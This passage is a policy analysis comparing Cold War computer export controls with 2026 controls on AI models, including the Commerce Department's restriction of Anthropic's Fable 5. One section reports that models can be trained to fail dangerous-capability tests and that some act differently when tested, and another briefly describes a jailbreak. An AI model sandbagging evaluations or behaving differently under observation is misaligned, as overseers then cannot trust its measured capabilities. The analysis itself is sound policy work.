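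The two bounds cross when the best uncontrollable machine can do all the work that the control is meant to prevent. The researchers forecast that the lower bound would pass the group at 7,000 in 1997 and the group at 10,000 a year or two later. After that, the control would have no basis unless someone found important new uses for still faster computers. The researchers thought this likely, especially in military operations, but they had already seen it fail to happen elsewhere. Basic nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the traditional reasons for controlling computers, no longer needed machines above the lower bound.

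The study's method was much better than its data. Companies' estimates of how many units were too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The military requirements were all American, so they may overstate what scientists need when they have learned to manage with poor hardware. The study also took only about three months. The researchers knew about most of these weaknesses and recommended redoing the analysis at least once a year.

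Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, repeated the exercise and found controls on hardware "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found plenty of military applications, but had difficulty finding one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that a lack of controllable computers would seriously hold back.

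### Ten years of revisions

The government acted on the first study in January 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers, from close allies, which needed no license, to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan. The limit for that tier at first depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. The later figures come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

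| When | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 1993 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | Licenses for the third tier |
| Announced July 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military | Licenses for the third tier |
| Announced February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Licenses for the third tier |
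| Announced August 2000 | 28,000 | Licenses for the third tier |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Licenses for the third tier, all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Licenses for the third tier, all buyers |
| December 2003 | 190,000, up from 28,000 | Being on the control list at all |

The figure of 190,000 MTOPS appears twice because the United States had two limits. From 2002, exporters could send a computer below 190,000 MTOPS to China under a general exception, without an individual license, but a computer above 28,000 MTOPS was still on the control list. In December 2003 the United States raised the control-list limit to 190,000 MTOPS to match an international agreement. After that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), a computer of up to 190,000 MTOPS needed no license except for embargoed and sanctioned countries.

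The government did not follow the advice to review the limits every year. It left the civilian limit for the third tier at 7,000 for three and a half years, then announced five increases in the next two and a half. The limit rose 27-fold over those six years. Congress had slowed the process in 1997 by requiring the president to justify some increases in writing and then wait six months.

The last increases also had little to do with the upper bound. In 2002 officials reportedly chose 190,000 MTOPS because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors had that rating. By 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a license for export to China under the 1996 limit.

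By then few people defended the measure. In 2000 and 2001, Congress's auditors, the Defense Science Board and a Washington research institute had all recommended dropping MTOPS. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he would end the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but a law still required them. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, replaced MTOPS with another hardware rating, which counts only additions and multiplications of large floating-point numbers.

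### The auditors' objection

Senator Thad Cochran, whose subcommittee oversaw export controls, asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine the evidence for the 1996 limits. GAO published its findings in *Export Controls* (1998).

The GAO agreed that computers were getting faster and harder to control, but objected that nobody had shown where the lower bound was. Goodman and colleagues had not calculated the cost of tracking machines below a certain level, though they had written that it would be too high. They had also covered only American uses of such computers, when they were supposed to assess how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. Their lead author explained that the government did not collect the necessary data. The administration went ahead without doing its own threat assessment.

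The limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS, even though the study had concluded that computers below 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. Officials could not explain the lower figure or produce any document showing how they had arrived at it.

The Energy Department did later study one threat, nuclear weapons, and reported in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. Its findings suggest that no single threshold could have been right for every country. A new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on a personal computer. India and Pakistan had just tested weapons, and the test data let them make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. China stood to gain the most, particularly if a treaty banned testing.

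William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, replied at a hearing on the day the report came out (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). He argued that the market had settled the question, because what the study had predicted would be on sale in 1998 was on sale. He had brought a new IBM chip, smaller than a fingernail, that rated well over 2,000 MTOPS by itself. A 1993 supercomputer, at 195 MTOPS, was about half as powerful as an ordinary new desktop.

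He also disputed the GAO's finding that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restriction. The legal test of foreign availability was whether foreign suppliers could provide comparable machines in sufficient quantity. Reinsch said that a weapons program needed only four or five machines, perhaps ten, and that his staff had found second-hand ones on websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel. Finally, he argued that computers were not the bottleneck in weapons production, since American engineers had used machines below 1,000 MTOPS to build the weapons then in service.

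Reinsch was right about the technology. In a later review published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the administration found that widely available machines had more than overtaken the 1995 limits. But his sales figures do not establish where control became impossible. Manufacturers had sold only a few thousand machines rated from 5,000 to 10,000 MTOPS, and companies disagreed about whether they could keep track of that many, with estimates of the limit ranging from 200 to several thousand.

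Relaxing the limits also helped make the machines available, as the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told the auditors. The export figures are consistent with this. American firms exported 301 high-performance computers in the 1995 fiscal year and 3,330 in 1997. Most went to allies, and falling prices would have raised sales anyway, but some of the machines on those second-hand websites were probably there because Washington had allowed their export. When a government measures the lower bound after loosening a control, the result therefore partly reflects its own decision.

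### Personal computers and encryption keys

Personal computers had already shown that once mass-market products reach a threshold, the limit mainly obstructs the exporters who obey it. Apple began selling personal computers in 1977 and IBM in 1981, and soon manufacturers around the world were making them by the million and selling them through a great many dealers. The Commerce Department gave up controlling the first wave, including the IBM PC-XT, in January 1985. The next significant relaxation came only in August 1988, after Congress had passed a new trade law, and faster personal computers were on sale throughout that time.

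Encryption is a harder case to dismiss, because key length was an exact measure. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the time an attacker needs to try them all. In the early 1990s, the US government generally allowed companies to export mass-market encryption software only with keys of up to 40 bits, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Anyone could check whether a product complied, and there was no argument like the one over what MTOPS left out.

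The control collapsed anyway. Programmers outside the United States could write strong encryption from published methods, and longer keys added almost no burden for users, while computers got better at breaking short ones. Reinsch told the senators that people had recently broken 56-bit encryption by using thousands of computers together. American companies were selling products that thieves would soon be able to break to foreigners who could get better ones elsewhere. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review.

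With MTOPS, officials could blame the measure. The encryption limit had an excellent measure and failed because the lower bound had passed it.

### Where the two bounds lie for a model

For models, the lower bound is the ability of the best model that a forbidden user can get anyway, usually the best open-weight model. By the tests that Goodman and colleagues applied to computers, published weights are about as hard to control as a product can be. They are beyond control on the day the developer publishes them, with no two-year wait for a second-hand market. A hosted model is close to the most controllable kind of product.

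The upper bound on the threshold is the lowest level of ability that would let a user do the harm the control is meant to prevent. This bound is much harder to find for models than it was for computers. Goodman and colleagues could ask a Navy forecaster which computer the forecast needed. No practitioner can say how capable a model must be before a criminal group can use it to shut down a hospital network, because nobody has a record of such attacks.

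In the British and American cyber tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. These scores can at least illustrate how the method would work. Suppose that an attacker could do serious damage only by reaching step 25. A threshold between the two scores would then cover the models that could do the damage without restricting weaker ones. If step 15 were enough, the bounds would already have crossed, because Kimi K3 gets past that step on average, and restricting the American models would not protect anyone from that kind of attack.

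Open models are only about three months behind the frontier, so the yearly review that Goodman and colleagues recommended for computers would be much too slow for AI models.

### Four measures for a model

A regulation that restricts models by their ability to do harm must specify how to measure that ability. The American rule of January 2025 used training compute, and China's draft of October 2026 adds parameter count and rank. Tests of dangerous capability are a fourth possible measure.

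| Measure | When the developer knows the result | How it ages | How to get under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Developers need less compute for the same ability | Train on a stronger model's answers; spend more compute when the model runs |
| Parameter count | Before training | Smaller models reach the ability of larger ones | Use fewer parameters and more data |
| Benchmark rank | After release, and it can change any day | The order updates itself, but the benchmark wears out | Hold back results, or choose which version to submit |
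| Tests of dangerous capability | After training | Models reach the top score, or questions leak | Train the model to do badly on the test |

**Training compute** is the measure most like MTOPS. Both count arithmetic operations without measuring how well the software uses them. Training compute also leaves out what happens outside the main training run. Through distillation, a developer can train a new model on a stronger model's outputs and gain some of its ability with much less compute. A developer can also let a model work longer on each question, or run many copies and choose the best answer. This is a little like clustering, where the buyer assembles the extra computing power after the sale.

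A limit on **parameter count** is easier to state than a limit on compute, but also easier to avoid. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens would use the same compute but stay well below China's proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters. The draft's separate compute condition would still cover that model, which is a good reason to have both.

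**Rank** was the basis of the American and Japanese list of the ten or so fastest computers, which lasted seven years. Like China's "top ten" criterion, the list adjusted automatically as the industry advanced, but it had the same main defect. A top-ten rule covers the tenth-best model whether or not it is dangerous and leaves out the eleventh even if it could do just as much harm.

**Tests of dangerous capability** come closest to the question that Goodman and colleagues asked military users, which was whether a particular machine could do a particular job. They cost more than the other measures, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. A model may fail once and succeed on the tenth attempt, or fail until someone gives it better tools. A developer that wants a low score can train the model to refuse or make mistakes on the tested subjects, and whoever later obtains the weights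 may be able to undo that training. Some models also recognize that they are being tested and act differently. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

### How quickly a limit of 10^26 goes out of date

Goodman and colleagues noticed that the computing power needed to solve a given military problem tended to fall over time as engineers found better algorithms. The same happens in AI, where it matters more because algorithms improve much faster.

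Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations of training today, so that a limit at 10^26 just catches it, and that the compute needed falls either threefold or tenfold a year.

| | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Chips needed after two years, for a 116-day run | About 1,100 | 100 |

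The last row is based on chips that perform 10^15 operations a second. The developer needs 10,000 of these chips today. In the slower case, after two years the limit does not cover any model that has the dangerous ability and took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train. In the faster case, it does not cover a model that a small company could train on a hundred chips.

If 10^26 was the right threshold for some ability when the American rule adopted it in January 2025, by the time China proposed it 21 months later it was about 7 times too high at the slower rate and 56 times too high at the faster one.

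The best-known measurement of the real rate is close to the slower case. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold fall each year. The margin of error ran from five to fourteen months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate covers only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later training on particular skills, where developers have since made large gains, so the rate for an ability such as hacking could well be higher now.

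Even the slower case is much faster than the chip progress that officials could not keep up with in the 1990s. Reinsch told the senators that chips double in performance every 18 months, the usual version of Moore's law, which is about 1.6-fold a year. The limit of 7,000 MTOPS stayed in place for three and a half years, long enough for chips to improve about fivefold. In the same time, at threefold a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall by a factor of 47.

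Officials would also have to lower a compute limit every year to keep a fixed ability under control, whereas the MTOPS limits only went up. They could keep raising those because faster machines had become commonplace and controls could no longer prevent many of the military uses below the old limits. But as chips improve, developers will use more compute for ordinary products, which is an argument for raising the limit on models. Raising it would let more dangerous models through, while lowering it would require the government to license a growing number of harmless ones.

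Goodman and colleagues suggested using a low threshold to trigger a closer look at a sale without deciding the outcome, which would avoid part of this problem. For models, officials could set a compute figure low enough to leave room for progress, then use capability tests to decide which models above it to restrict. In the illustration, a trigger of 10^25 would still catch models with the dangerous ability for two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, but for only one year if it falls tenfold. Either way, officials would have to test many harmless models, and they would need enough skilled testers to finish before the results went out of date.

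## Deciding individual licenses

A firm could still sell a communist country a computer above the threshold if it got permission for that sale. In the mid-1970s COCOM's members refused very few of these requests, but they were often slow to approve them, and the delays usually began in Washington.

### One sale, from Washington to Paris

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell an embargoed computer to a Polish weather service in 1977. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes the route the manufacturer's request for an exception would take.

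The request starts at the State Department's Office of East-West Trade. It then goes to Working Group I, where office directors from the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury review it with advice from the CIA. They look at the computer's specifications, who will use it and for what, and whether the buyer could get an equivalent from outside COCOM. If they cannot agree, the case goes to deputy assistant secretaries and then, if they cannot agree either, to assistant secretaries.

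Once Washington backs the sale, American delegates present the request at the weekly meeting in Paris. All the other governments have to agree, and they have 18 days to decide. If they have not decided by then, the case automatically comes back two weeks later. From day 32, the Americans can extend the request one week at a time or give up.

A government that reserves its opinion blocks the sale until it gives an answer, just as if it had objected.

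The same American committees reviewed requests from the other members. If a British firm wanted to sell a computer to Poland, Working Group I reviewed the request, and the case could go up the same two levels during the 18 days.

### Forty extra days

A presidential task force found that getting COCOM's approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases. American exporters complained about this, but Congress's auditors found that their own government reserved its opinion on more requests than other members did, and for longer. The auditors looked at 76 requests that the United States had received from COCOM in 1977, and found that its delegates in Paris often could not explain the delay. Some American export officials did not know that the deadlines existed. Five departments had to agree on a response within 18 days, and the auditors concluded that the review "isn't designed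 to provide a response within the required time frame".

Some foreign firms and governments blamed the delays on the clumsiness of the American system, while others suspected Washington of holding up their sales to help American competitors. French officials accused COCOM's members more generally of blocking a rival's product until they could make it themselves. Whether or not these suspicions were fair, they were bound to arise in a system that let any member delay a competitor's sale without giving reasons.

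### What a low refusal rate can mean

The Office of Technology Assessment published these case counts:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 0.9% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1.2% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 3.4% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 2.9% |

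These numbers may mean that the control was weak. The members had agreed not to sell these goods and then let most of them through, and the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. In COCOM's early years, Washington also had a legal reason to approve exceptions. The Battle Act called for ending American aid to allies that shipped embargoed goods, unless the president found that ending it would harm American security. A COCOM exception gave the president grounds for that finding, so American officials could avoid cutting off an ally's aid by agreeing to the sale.

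But a strong control would also produce a low refusal rate. A firm that expects a refusal has little reason to prepare an application, and its government has little reason to use up goodwill by presenting one. Withdrawals equaled or outnumbered refusals in all four years, which suggests that some applicants expected a refusal.

In 1976, members approved 84 percent of requests by number but only 36 percent by value. Withdrawn requests totaled $187 million, more than the $162 million that members approved. They averaged about $5 million each, compared with less than $200,000 for an approved request. A few huge deals could account for this, and withdrawals totaled only $9 million in 1977. The figures don't include reasons for the withdrawals, so some of the buyers may have changed their minds.

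Many of the most difficult cases never reached the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it approached the other governments directly at a high level. American agencies could also turn down an American exporter's request before the committee in Paris saw it.

A high approval rate may also mean that the list was too broad. In 1974 the members approved about a hundred sales for each one they refused. If those decisions were right, the embargo was delaying many harmless sales to stop a few dangerous ones.

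The counts do not establish which explanation mattered most. Nobody recorded the sales that firms decided not to propose, and the number of refusals does not show what buyers did with the machines they received. The withdrawals are reasonable evidence of some deterrence, though, and a good reason not to treat the refusal rate as a measure of how strict the control was.

The United States was both the strictest member and the biggest applicant. In 1977 it objected in 30 of the 31 cases that the committee refused. The Office estimated that it also made about half of all requests, although the case counts for these four years put its share at 39 to 44 percent. COCOM refused none of the American requests. Excluding them raises the 1977 refusal rate from 2.9 to 4.6 percent (31 of 668 cases).

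American requests had already passed U.S. review, the strictest in COCOM, before they reached Paris, which may explain the apparent favoritism. British and Japanese requests faced that review only after their own governments had approved them.

### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

In early June 2026 the United States had no comparable process for deciding who could use an AI model. By August it had an officially voluntary review, and the government had shown developers what could happen if officials were unhappy with a release.

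President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. It also required them to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and electronic spying, decides which models qualify.

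A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. A public release may come later still. A draft in May had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

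The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. An essay in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing by order anyway, because he had not invoked a statute that allows it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out weaknesses of a voluntary review: developers might decline to take part, the definition might cover too few models, and the time might be too short to find the risks.

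On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model for general use. Three days later it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. This was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment.

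Anthropic shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, apart from lawful residents. Anthropic would have had to establish each user's citizenship or immigration status. The order covered the company's own foreign employees as well.

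The letter did not explain the government's reasons in detail. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, later gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) summarizes. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by his account it turned to export controls only after the company refused.

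Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration, Fable had found a few known, minor vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company said that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

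Other explanations circulated too. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, also points to the company's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications firm, and to its long quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The technical dispute is the best documented of these explanations, but it does not explain why the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

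On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Commerce dropped the license requirement for the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed offline.

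Commerce lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Commerce kept the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The government therefore gained some influence over future models, which an ordinary decision on two existing products would not have given it.

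On the day that Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, though it had planned to open the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead the next day. On 21 July Google said that it too had given the government early access to a new model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

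OpenAI never received an order like Anthropic's, so a count of refusals would omit its case, just as COCOM's count omitted the requests that firms withdrew. The Center, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that a request made under those conditions was not really voluntary. This inference about OpenAI's motives is reasonable, because the company postponed its planned launch two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's.

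### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the voluntary review framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. They asked developers to submit nearly finished models. The government would keep each submitted model in a secure environment for up to 30 days and log all access, and the developer's own staff would face limits on using it. Officials from several agencies would review the model.

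Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid the delay, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The framework also excludes the Chinese open-weight models that concern Washington most, although a voluntary American review could hardly have covered them.

By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In mid-October it was still unpublished. Outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether participating companies could also share their models with foreign governments, all of which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unresolved.

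Around the same time, the White House and several leading companies released a separate document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path toward self-regulation. The commitment did not replace the framework. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

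### Is hosted access an export?

The June order depended on the legal claim that a company exports a model by letting someone abroad use it. No COCOM official had to make such a claim about a mainframe. Someone in Lyon who uses Fable 5 receives text, but never the model's weights, architecture or source code, so it is not obvious that Anthropic has exported anything except that text.

Commerce's main export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover physical goods, technology and source code. A company exports technology or source code when it sends it abroad electronically or, under the deemed-export rule, releases it to a foreigner inside the United States. The dispute is over what a hosted model "releases", and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

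The weights fit most easily into the rules because they are the technology itself, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would therefore apply only to foreign employees who work with them directly, and Rozenshtein warns that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the security problem.

Individual answers might count as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable wrote out the missing steps for building such software, that answer could be controlled technology, and the user would certainly have received it. But Commerce imposed its requirement on the two models by name. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce did not mention particular answers or identify any controlled items they might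 help someone build.

The government's case is weakest on **access to the running model**, which is what the order restricted. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not yet been revealed to anyone. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

The government's best argument is that access to a model gives away part of the technology, even if the weights are never transferred, because distillation needs only the model's replies. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers of using this method. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that a skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not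 make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

This is a persuasive reading of the regulations, but it does not show that distillation is harmless. A determined laboratory may gain more from a frontier model's answers than from reverse-engineering a typical program. Distillation requires a large number of queries, though, so the risk would be a much better argument for limiting suspicious accounts than for banning all foreign users, including those with routine requests.

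In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Its passage suggests that the House also doubted whether existing law clearly covered such use.

The two provisions that Commerce cited also fit the order poorly. One concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits frontier models better but doesn't settle whether using a model is an export.

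The Treasury might have tried sanctions law, which it already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers, and it gives the Treasury no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The company Legion Legaltech raised the exemption in a lawsuit against the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the legal question much less urgent but did not resolve it.

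China and the United States have since written rules that do not depend on whether remote access counts as an export. China's draft catalogue exempts online access, and the American rule of November 2026 on remote computing requires a license for shipping the chips, which is clearly an export.

### COCOM's exceptions and the 2026 decisions compared

| | COCOM exception, 1970s | Commerce letter, June 2026 | Review framework, August 2026 |
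|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | All members, unanimously | The Commerce Department | Officials from several agencies |
| Criteria | Specifications, user, use, and availability elsewhere | None published | Closed, state of the art and a security risk, reportedly without clear definitions |
| Deadline | 18 days, then two weeks, then weekly extensions | None | Up to 30 days |
| Secrecy | Confidential, though national lists revealed most of what it covered | Confidential until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June | Text unpublished and benchmark classified |
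| Recourse | The member government could invoke its national interest | Negotiation or a lawsuit | No enforceable rights under the order |

COCOM's criteria left room for judgment, but exporters knew roughly what officials would ask. One question was whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic raised this point when it said that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. Hoefer distinguishes an added-risk test, which would take such alternatives into account, from a capability test, which would make any model that can do something dangerous a candidate for control regardless of what else is on the market. He thinks agencies will drift toward the capability test because it is easier to apply. To apply the added-risk test, officials would need current knowledge of every rival model.

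The security argument for the capability test is serious. A government can allow a release later, but it cannot take back what an attacker has already learned or copied. If officials wait for proof that a model adds to the danger, the proof may come from an attack. This supports stopping a release briefly while someone checks. It is a weaker reason to restrict one developer's model while leaving comparable ones alone, since an attacker could quickly switch to those.

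Secrecy also has a real purpose. If the government published its cyber benchmark, developers could train models to score just below the limit, and attackers could learn which abilities worried the NSA most. Publicly warning about a jailbreak that still worked would encourage people to use it. But officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish who must submit a model, how long the review takes, and what kinds of findings lead to a restriction. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release, but Hoefer finds no public standard connecting test results to consequences.

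Without one, outsiders cannot tell a security decision from a political one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the June order. The Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that a president could use these powers to hold back a disfavored company's model while approving a competitor's, and nobody could check. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in a post on X that Forlini quotes, complained of "secret, voluntary rules".

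A COCOM member could also hide a commercial motive behind a security objection, as the French suspected. But it had to object in front of the other governments, whose officials knew the technology and had their own case to argue. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did not have to persuade any other government.

The recent record on **deadlines** is better than COCOM's. The Anthropic order lasted 18 days, the same time that COCOM allowed for a first decision and that Washington often exceeded. But the order cut off models that Anthropic's customers had already begun to use, whereas COCOM reviews delayed computers that had not yet been delivered. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering their defensive work.

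Delays also matter more for frontier models than they did for computers. Goodman and colleagues assumed in 1995 that governments could keep track of a new computer for about two years, and 40 days is about 5 percent of that. A 30-day review takes up about a third of frontier models' three-month lead over the best open-weight ones, and the 90 days in the May draft would have taken up nearly all of it. The lead probably shrinks by somewhat less than the length of the review, because competitors cannot distill a model before it is available to them, so the review slows some of them down too.

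The appeal process may be the hardest part of licensing to repair. A firm had no standing in COCOM, but its government could argue for the sale, keep extending the request and, in rare cases, go ahead without COCOM's approval. When a government restricts a model made by its own company, the company has no government to argue for it. Anthropic could negotiate directly with a cabinet secretary and get a decision in under three weeks. A small developer probably could not, and a lawsuit might outlast the commercial life of its model.

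Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous releases, along with independent testing and protection against favoritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Court review that took a year would not help much, so a workable law would also need restrictions to expire after a set time unless officials can justify them. Under COCOM's rules, by contrast, a sale stayed blocked when the members ran out of time.

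## Allowing use while keeping control of the machine

From about 1968, COCOM's members allowed some powerful computers into communist countries under safeguards, which were conditions on how the buyer used the machine and who monitored it. The historian Mario Daniels, whom Gong quotes, calls the American arrangements for the Soviet Union a "special, unusually elaborate international regime".

### Two British computers for Serpukhov

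One early dispute was over computers for the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, south of Moscow. The institute had the world's most powerful particle accelerator, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, had agreed in 1967 to run joint experiments there. The institute ordered two 1906A computers from the British firm International Computers Limited to handle the data.

The British government had still not granted export licenses in February 1970, according to a *Times* article kept in the CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971). In October a minister told Parliament that Britain was talking to its allies about selling computers to communist countries "subject to the provision of adequate safeguards" (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1970). Prime Minister Edward Heath raised the sale with President Nixon in December.

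The following March, the MP Tam Dalyell asked whether Nixon wanted Britain to insist on inspecting the site and limiting what the computers could do. Heath would say only that talks were continuing (Hansard, 1971). By then the computers were causing "serious friction" between the two allies, according to *Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War*.

In July 1971 Heath announced that the Americans had withdrawn their objection. The contract for the computers, worth over £5 million, would include conditions to ensure that the institute used them "solely for peaceful purposes" (Hansard, 1971). He did not say what the conditions were, but they had given the Americans a way to accept a sale they had opposed.

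### The American rules of 1974

In March 1974 the United States adopted standard terms for such sales. Kissinger and Flanigan signed the directive on Nixon's behalf, and a copy survives among the papers in CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). It raised the ceiling for easier approval from a processing data rate of 8 million bits a second to 32 million. COCOM would automatically approve a computer below the new ceiling 28 days after receiving the request, provided that:

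- the exporting government had assured COCOM about the user and the use;
- the buyer had signed a statement promising peaceful use, granting access to the site and agreeing to report significant changes;
- the seller would visit every month, or every quarter for weaker machines, and report on what it found.

Officials would review anything more powerful case by case and approve it only for "demonstrably peaceful applications".

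The rules made the company responsible for most of the monitoring. Its engineers understood the machine and had a reason to be in the building, which might not have been true of a government inspector. But they also had a conflict of interest, because their employer hoped to sell the customer more computers.

### Conditions for a travel agency

A 1975 proposal to sell IBM computers to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency, shows how detailed the conditions could become. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, sent the commerce secretary an interagency task force's report on the sale (Ellsworth, 1975, *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*).

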